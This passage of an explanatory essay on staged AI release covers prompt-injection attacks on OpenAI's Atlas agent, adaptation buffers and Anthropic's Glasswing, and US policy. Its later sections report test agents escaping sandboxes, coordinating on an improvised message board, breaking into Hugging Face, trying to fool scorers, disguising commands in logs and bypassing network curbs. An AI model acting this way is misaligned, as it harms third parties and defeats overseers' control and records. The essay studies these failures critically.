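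OpenAI met the problem with Atlas, a web browser it launched in October 2025 with an agent that can click and type for the user. Soon after the launch, outside researchers showed that a few words hidden in a document could change what the agent did (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how, by that December, the company had trained a model to invent attacks, try them on a simulated copy of the agent and improve them. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

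OpenAI retrained the agent to resist the new attacks and released the update to every Atlas user. It compared this with the familiar security practice of attacking real systems, reacting to the failures and releasing fixes. The comparison is fair, although OpenAI found these attacks through its own search, before it had seen criminals use them. OpenAI also conceded that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder objected to the comparison with scams, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only OpenAI can repair its agent.

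Defences improved over the following year. By mid-2025, attacks that researchers had written in advance no longer worked on the leading models, according to the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). But many people still got past the defences in a public competition that tested 13 models (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). By autumn 2026, attacks reused from that competition worked less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

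Kurakin and colleagues then built a team of AI agents that shared notes and kept revising their attacks, and it could reliably trick even models that had seemed robust. Every model they tested became easier to trick as the attacking agents became more capable. The results don't directly measure the danger to customers, because the researchers had switched off Gemini's external protections and asked only for harmless actions. But a defence that works now may fail as attackers become more capable, even if nobody changes it.

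Some researchers now acknowledge that their defences have this limit. *RAISED* (2026) claims that its method resists prewritten attacks, but leaves open whether it resists attackers who adapt to it. The researchers in Zorz's article also developed a defence. Prewritten attacks got past it less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who could revise their attacks over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 easily attacked tasks.

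For this reason, many specialists now put their main defences outside the model. Security experts from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, wrote that "the model is never the control" in guidance quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). They want a separate program to check each action before the agent carries it out and refuse any that nobody has expressly allowed. This is the nearest thing to a parameterised query. An attacker can still fool the model, but the separate program limits what the model can then do.

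These outside controls have weaknesses too. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) that lists of approved commands had sometimes made attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. The strictest designs separate the model that reads untrusted text from the part of the system that decides what to do. No mainstream agent product had adopted these designs when SC Media published the trade article *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* in 2026. The article attributes this to customers wanting agents that read their private data, take in outside material and act on both, which is the combination that makes an attack worthwhile.

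### One change for every user

AI companies have a large advantage over the people who maintained the early internet because they can replace a model they host without users having to do anything. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for every ChatGPT user in about a day, whereas administrators still hadn't patched most of the servers in Rescorla's OpenSSL study after two weeks. Companies can't do this with models they don't host, and replacing a model can't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending a letter of resignation.

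The same control lets a company spread a mistake just as fast. Administrators who were slow to install OpenSSL's first patch avoided the new fault in it, but ChatGPT's users could not delay the April update, which reached all of them in two days. OpenAI could have widened access more slowly, but that would have helped only if it had been looking for the right problem, because the A/B test was already a small release and the company thought the results were good.

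A quick rollback also requires a better earlier version. OpenAI had one when it rolled back in April 2025, but it had none for its Atlas agent. Every earlier version of the agent was also vulnerable to prompt injection, so the company could only release a model that was more resistant to it.

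## Is there time to adapt?

OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT in a day, but a hospital may need months to replace an old computer system. Gradual release gives society time to prepare only if defences improve faster than dangerous abilities spread. In cybersecurity, researchers have measured how quickly those abilities spread, and Anthropic has tested giving defenders a head start on a large scale.

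### What opens and closes the buffer

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, set out the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was answering people who think the only way to stop terrorists from misusing AI is to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands indefinitely. Training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government trying to restrict access to one ability would therefore have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers, which Toner thinks would be invasive and ineffective.

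She would instead use the buffer, the time before the ability spreads. It opens when people can clearly forecast what criminals or terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, which may be before any model can fully do it. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already opened for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this. The buffer closes when the ability becomes widely available, for example when somebody publishes the weights of a model that has it. Society can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangers earlier or by delaying open releases for a while.

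The delay is useful only if people use it to prepare. Toner suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they will soon face, building new defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological threats, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and investing in vaccines and disease monitoring. She is not an expert in either field and offers these suggestions as a sketch.

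She also doubts that the buffer will always be long enough. A new technique might suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, or infrastructure companies might be very hard to reform. Her argument covers only misuse, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control.

### How far open models trail

One way to estimate the buffer is to measure how long open models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months.

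The lag may be longer for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seems to be shrinking.

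The gap could be smaller or larger than these numbers suggest. AISI did little to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be somewhat closer than they look. But *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If that applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. A US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

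The past lag between closed and open models may not hold after an unusually large advance. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results don't predict when open models will match them. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026.

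A candidate arrived on 14 August, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Z.ai had trained it specifically to find such flaws. In October, Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind the best closed models on a broader measure of hacking ability, which would place it slightly before Mythos Preview. Z.ai thought the model dangerous enough to stage its release, though very briefly, giving selected security partners access first and holding back the weights for two weeks.

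An open model also has to be cheap enough for criminals to run. The software developer jyn says in *a year to fix security* that anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3's smaller version day and night. In AISI's tests, an attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with the older closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched the clearest trial so far of an adaptation buffer. It judged its model Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for general release, so it instead gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

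Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that these partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Anthropic model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

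Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that browser makers used to think it unrealistic to eliminate exploits, so they tried only to make them so expensive that few attackers could afford them. Now, it says, "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." If a model can find most of the flaws in a program, the program's developers might get through them in months, rather than the years OpenBSD's developers took to find two thirds of theirs.

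But Mozilla has paid security staff who know their own code, and most copies of Firefox update themselves, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 of these projects. By 22 May the scans had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

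By then, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched. The project was less than seven weeks old, so the average leaves out any repair that takes longer than that.

Anthropic also publishes running totals for flaws of every severity. The security site Openwall (2026) recorded the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

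| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of flaws with a patch doubled, the number waiting for one tripled. Over those 164 days, the total reported grew by about 21 a day and the number patched by about three. Anthropic may have missed some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them, and it recently removed duplicates from its totals. Neither is likely to explain a gap this large. About 30,000 more possible flaws had not yet reached an outside reviewer or a maintainer.

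The model has therefore moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. Some maintainers were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports, and they asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Companies repairing their own code did much better. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

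### Doubts about the numbers

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nobody had patched the flaws. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Some of the secrecy is justified, because the details would help attackers. Anthropic's public ledger contains a code computed from each finding, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody has altered the record. But they can't use the codes to check whether an unpublished flaw is real or serious.

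In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) examined the ledger in September for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard, but he found only 202 in the ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. He also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who received five findings and confirmed only one as a vulnerability.

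Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the checked findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry may count as withdrawn merely because an edit to its details produced a new one. The difference in severity ratings matters more. If maintainers are right that many of these flaws are minor, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but Glasswing has also achieved less than the headline numbers suggest.

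Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had already patched before Anthropic reported them. The number is small, but it bears on Rescorla's old question of whether two people are likely to find the same flaw. If attackers soon have models like the defenders', they will probably find many of the same flaws, so reporting each one becomes more worthwhile and leaving it unpatched becomes more dangerous.

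### Who was left out

On 2 June Anthropic expanded access to Mythos Preview from roughly 50 to 200 organisations, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. That still excluded nearly every company, hospital and local government. Anthropic offered others its weaker models and some of the tools its partners had used.

Starting with the makers of widely used software made sense, because one repair at the source can protect everyone who installs it. But a small hospital that runs old software and has no technician to update it gets little from Glasswing, and it will face the same attackers as everyone else once the ability spreads. The Next Web article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says that, unlike a hospital, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week.

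Open models are useful to defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. An organisation that isn't on any company's access list can download such a model and run it privately, so the open release that ends the buffer also gives some defenders their first chance to use a strong model.

### Astra and the comparison with coordinated disclosure

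When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted only the model's full hacking abilities, to selected testers and later to defenders in its Daybreak programme, so ordinary users got the model's other benefits immediately. The drawback is that OpenAI has to rely on refusals and monitoring to stop misuse by anyone who opens an account, whereas Anthropic could prevent misuse of Mythos Preview mainly by choosing who had access. Astra's restrictions are also much less well documented than Glasswing, so it is hard to say how much defenders have gained from them.

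Both companies borrowed a principle from coordinated disclosure, that the people who can fix a flaw should learn of it before attackers do. Anthropic also practises coordinated disclosure itself, publishing a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) applies this policy to open-source programs, and to other software that the company has permission to examine.

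The comparison works for each flaw but not for the model. Even after people have fixed every flaw it has found, the model is still dangerous because it can look for more in new code.

The deadlines also differ. A researcher who promises a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw can keep that promise unless someone else finds the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI can't promise defenders a fixed period, because a competitor may publish the weights of a similar model at any time. Researchers have usually reported flaws without selling the tools they used to find them, whereas Glasswing and Daybreak, jyn notes, both became products after their initial funding. This gives each company an interest in describing its model as essential to defenders, though it doesn't make the programmes harmful.

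### How much protection a head start buys

Attackers now need very little time to exploit a published flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, cites a figure from another source that attackers exploit 28.3% of vulnerabilities within 24 hours of disclosure. This almost certainly covers only flaws known to have been exploited, since attackers never use most published vulnerabilities. Even so, owners have a day or less to protect their systems against more than a quarter of the flaws that matter most.

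AI makes delays in installing security patches more dangerous. By comparing a program before and after a patch, an expert can work out what the flaw was and attack machines that haven't been updated. Few people used to have the skill to do this. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built working exploits for 8 of them by itself. It also produced 8 exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, without seeing the source code, and each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

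On 29 October Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM-5.3, could do something similar. It built working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were already visible in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the organisation normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This secrecy helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

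The exposure formula introduced earlier gives a rough idea of what a head start is worth. Suppose again that 5% of machines never get a patch and that owners take 30 days to patch half of the others. With a head start of 120 days, about Epoch's four months, the share still exposed when attackers arrive is:

U(120) = 0.05 + 0.95 · 2^(−120/30) ≈ 0.11

So 11% of machines would still be exposed, compared with 98% if attackers arrived a day after the patch. Z.ai's two-week delay would leave 74% exposed, and a seven-month delay would leave about 6%. Slow owners would benefit much less. If they needed 90 days to patch half their machines, 43% would still be exposed after 120 days.

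These calculations use illustrative values, and real ones can be much worse. Rescorla's OpenSSL study found that, before the worm appeared, 60% of servers seemed likely to stay unpatched. If they had, a head start of any length would have left most servers exposed.

The formula also assumes that a patch exists on the first day, but only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported have one. If all those patches had been available for the full 120 days, the average exposure across the reported flaws would be 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.11, or about 89%. This figure exaggerates the danger, because many of the flaws are minor or hard to reach and some reports are only a few days old. But it suggests that hiring people to write and check patches would now do more good than adding another month to the buffer.

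A head start also works only while attackers can't use patches to find the flaws being fixed. Defenders who use the head start to publish thousands of fixes give attackers thousands of clues, and Epoch's result suggests that some attackers can already use them. Defenders therefore need to send updates to users almost as soon as a fix becomes visible, which Mozilla may manage but a maker of factory equipment probably can't.

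### Fraud, courts and schools

Society has to adapt to much more than hacking, but progress is harder to measure in areas without software patches. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability that has already spread to a given extent. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. With fraud, for example, a developer can train its model not to write the message, a bank can stop the payment, and an insurer can repay the victim.

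According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped one of Glasswing's partner banks detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to obtain the money. This is a single success, reported by the model's maker. The example doesn't show how many frauds the bank missed or how many honest payments it delayed, and most banks didn't have access to the model.

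Courts had no time to prepare before ChatGPT arrived. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers already had a duty to check their sources, so the court could respond without waiting for new legislation. That supports the view that institutions can adapt after a small shock. But lawyers around the world have kept citing invented cases since then, which shows that people can ignore a rule they know about for as long as they put off installing a security patch.

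Schools can respond to cheating within a term by moving essays from homework into an exam hall. But it may take years to discover whether pupils who grew up with a chatbot write or reason less well, so a staged release lasting a few months would do little to help schools adapt to any such harm.

### The government joins the queue

The US government took on a role in staged release on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government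 helps select.

The order also says that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order also addresses the shortage that Glasswing exposed. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. It also asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. It adds that a voluntary scheme leaves a gap if a major developer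 refuses to take part.

The review could leave other defenders with less time. If open developers keep working at their own pace, a 30-day government review shortens the buffer by 30 days. Under the same illustrative values, a company that gets 90 days instead of 120 has 17% of its machines still exposed at the end instead of 11%. The government's work during that month would have to make up for the added exposure.

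People disagree most about who chooses the early recipients. Before the order, the developers chose them. In July, CNBC reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval, citing two people familiar with the matter (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House said participation was voluntary.

The case for involving the government is that it knows more than an AI company about which power stations and payment systems the country can't do without, and that a company may be tempted to favour its best customers. But Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could use the power against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain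 risk shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the decision.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release. She objects to an informal process in which roughly 100 organisations had access and nobody outside knew why. That summer the government also used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, cutting off customers without warning. De Mooy wants published thresholds, written reasons, a right of appeal, and release by default when the time for review runs out. She argues that officials could keep their tests secret, as they have for decades while publishing the technical limits in export rules.

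The government finished the framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Alina Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The framework reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, although the release of a capable open model ends the buffer.

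## Failures before release, and the move to evidence at each stage

The case for releasing AI in steps depends on early failures being small and on failures in testing staying inside the company running the test. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test. In September another agent got past its restrictions during training. In both cases, OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible.

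### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well a new model can attack computer systems to learn which safeguards the model will need. In one test, ExploitGym, each agent's task is to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI would learn little about the abilities of a model that refused, so it turns off some of the usual safeguards and relies instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

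That isolation failed in July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's systems, some internal data, and four private code repositories. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the prototype accounted for most of the activity.

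Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face staff pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. The next day it worked out that its agents were the likely intruders and told Hugging Face.

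Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while exploring what it could do. A malicious intruder with the same access could probably have done a great deal of damage.

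### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's investigation found signs of trouble dating back to May. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open. It kept looking for a solution and tried to break into a shared internal service to get online. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in that service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May some agents had used what they learned there to reach the internet, and one internal team had seen some of this.

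On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the service as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic made the service unavailable, and this time staff discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. It also reported the flaw to the software's maker, as coordinated disclosure recommends.

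OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day agents got out through a different flaw. OpenAI had fixed one flaw, but its agents were still receiving tasks they couldn't complete and still sharing a service through which they could find each other. Similarly, after administrators patched Sendmail in 1988, the Morris worm came back through Fingerd.

OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the message board, and that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Either way, OpenAI already had much of the information it needed before any outsider came to harm. This is a problem for the idea that developers learn from failures,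 because the people who could have used these earlier failures didn't understand them in time.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI also let three outside researchers study the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board used in the attack. In about five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

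Many of the first agents to look for a way to cheat had received impossible tasks by accident, because the flaw they had to exploit could not give them a way in. They tried to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret code that counted as proof of success. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a code obtained improperly, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer.

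Early reports, including Fortune's, said the agents searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. One acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Agents also joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. Testing one agent at a time would miss most of this.

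The agents also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale. Anyone investigating a computer break-in always has to consider that the intruder may have altered the logs, and AI developers now have the same problem with the records of their own tests.

The investigation had serious limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, though they had originally planned for two. They had around 1,300 very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI decided which dates they could study, and the May incidents and its planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they marked any important removals that the text did not otherwise explain.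 They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

They also admit that they weighed the risk that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI's analysis found that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but it also means that OpenAI was watching its customers' models more closely than a research model with fewer safeguards. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security will not be enough by itself, because agents keep getting better at finding ways out.

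### A second failure in September

OpenAI responded with its first pause. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites both the break-in and early evidence of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability as reasons for the pause.

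OpenAI also isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes. Automated monitors watch models that use tools, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. OpenAI wanted the monitors to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If the alert suggested a serious security violation, staff had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

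On 20 September an agent in a training run was looking for information about the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer there. It then tested its network restrictions, found a gap, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. After the chatbot answered a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions, 14 of them containing clues from its task, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

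Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. If the August rule covered this run, the stop came about two hours late.

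OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from a Chinese technology site, reports that the halt lasted 11 days, which fits that date if the count starts from the incident.

The company also gave up training that model, although its rewards had correctly penalised what the agent did. The penalty might have taught the model not to do it again, but it could only come after the model had reached the outside world. Training by reward is a form of trial and error, so a developer can rely on it only if the trials are harmless.

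In July, OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for 11 days before it detected the activity that led it to discover the break-in. In September, detection took 15 minutes, which is good evidence that the company had learned something. But it had improved its monitoring much more than its ability to act on what the monitors found.

### Two readings of the same incidents

Companies other than OpenAI also had such failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face incident, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website.

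A supporter of gradual release can find a lot to like in OpenAI's response. The company published a detailed account that made it look careless and let outsiders examine the agents' reasoning. It paused valuable training twice, and it noticed the second failure far sooner than the first. The failures happened in a test and a training run, so OpenAI could learn from them before selling the models. The September agent only asked a chatbot some questions, which was far less than the July agents did.

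Critics can answer that Hugging Face didn't know about OpenAI's test and never agreed to take part. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face's own staff had to detect and contain the attack. The damage was limited partly because the agents, like the author of the Morris worm, didn't set out to destroy anything, and OpenAI can't take much credit for that.

The second failure also came after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its controls, and the agent again reached the internet from an environment that should have prevented it. The agent used a different gap this time, but so had the July agents after OpenAI closed the first one. A developer that closes each gap after an agent finds it is practising penetrate and patch.

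According to ITPro, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on those claims.

I think the critics are right about consent, and the supporters are right that OpenAI improved.

The incidents also changed what OpenAI asks for before a model moves to the next stage, and those changes matter more to the wider dispute than who was to blame.

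### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as applying to a system only "in a given context". An argument about a chatbot, for example, would not cover the same model once it could read a company's email. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that safety cases could help companies regulate themselves and help governments regulate companies.

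A safety case for a training run might start with the claim that the run won't harm anyone outside the company. Its author would divide this into smaller claims that people can check, such as that the model can't reach the internet, that a monitor will detect it if it does, and that somebody will stop the run in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of tests in which experts try to break out of the sandbox.

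OpenAI says its safety case for the September run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection helped little while nobody acted on it.

Some illustrative numbers show how much this last step matters. Let a be the chance that the model gets out, b the chance that the monitor misses it, and c the chance that nobody stops the run in time after an alert. If these are independent, the chance of an escape that nobody stops is:

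a · [1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)]

If a is 1% and both b and c are 5%, the result is about one in 1,000. If c rises to 50%, it is about one in 190, even though the sandbox and the monitor are as good as before.

A safety case that proves wrong is still useful because it shows which belief the company has to correct. But someone had already judged this one good enough to start the run.

On 28 September, eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. According to the Indian Express' summary, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say developers should check training tasks for faults, avoid rewarding models that cheat, and track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, stopping if this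 passes a set threshold. They should also attack their own sandboxes, keep records that agents can't alter, and have monitors that pause a run automatically.

Much of this guidance was a response to recent failures. Faulty tasks had helped start the cheating in July, agents had disguised some of their commands, and the September run had not stopped by itself. Another guideline, meant as prevention, is that the automated graders that reward a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions.

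OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody has seen before. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

### Reviews between stages

On 18 November OpenAI described a process that does cover deployment. It has three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how the model will behave. As the model gets access to more of the world, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the system around it.

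OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they shouldn't be able to contact. Much like a bug bounty, this lets OpenAI learn from deliberate attacks and find some holes before an agent uses them during a real run.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models that had reached the Critical level. The new reviews start earlier and don't require a Critical rating.

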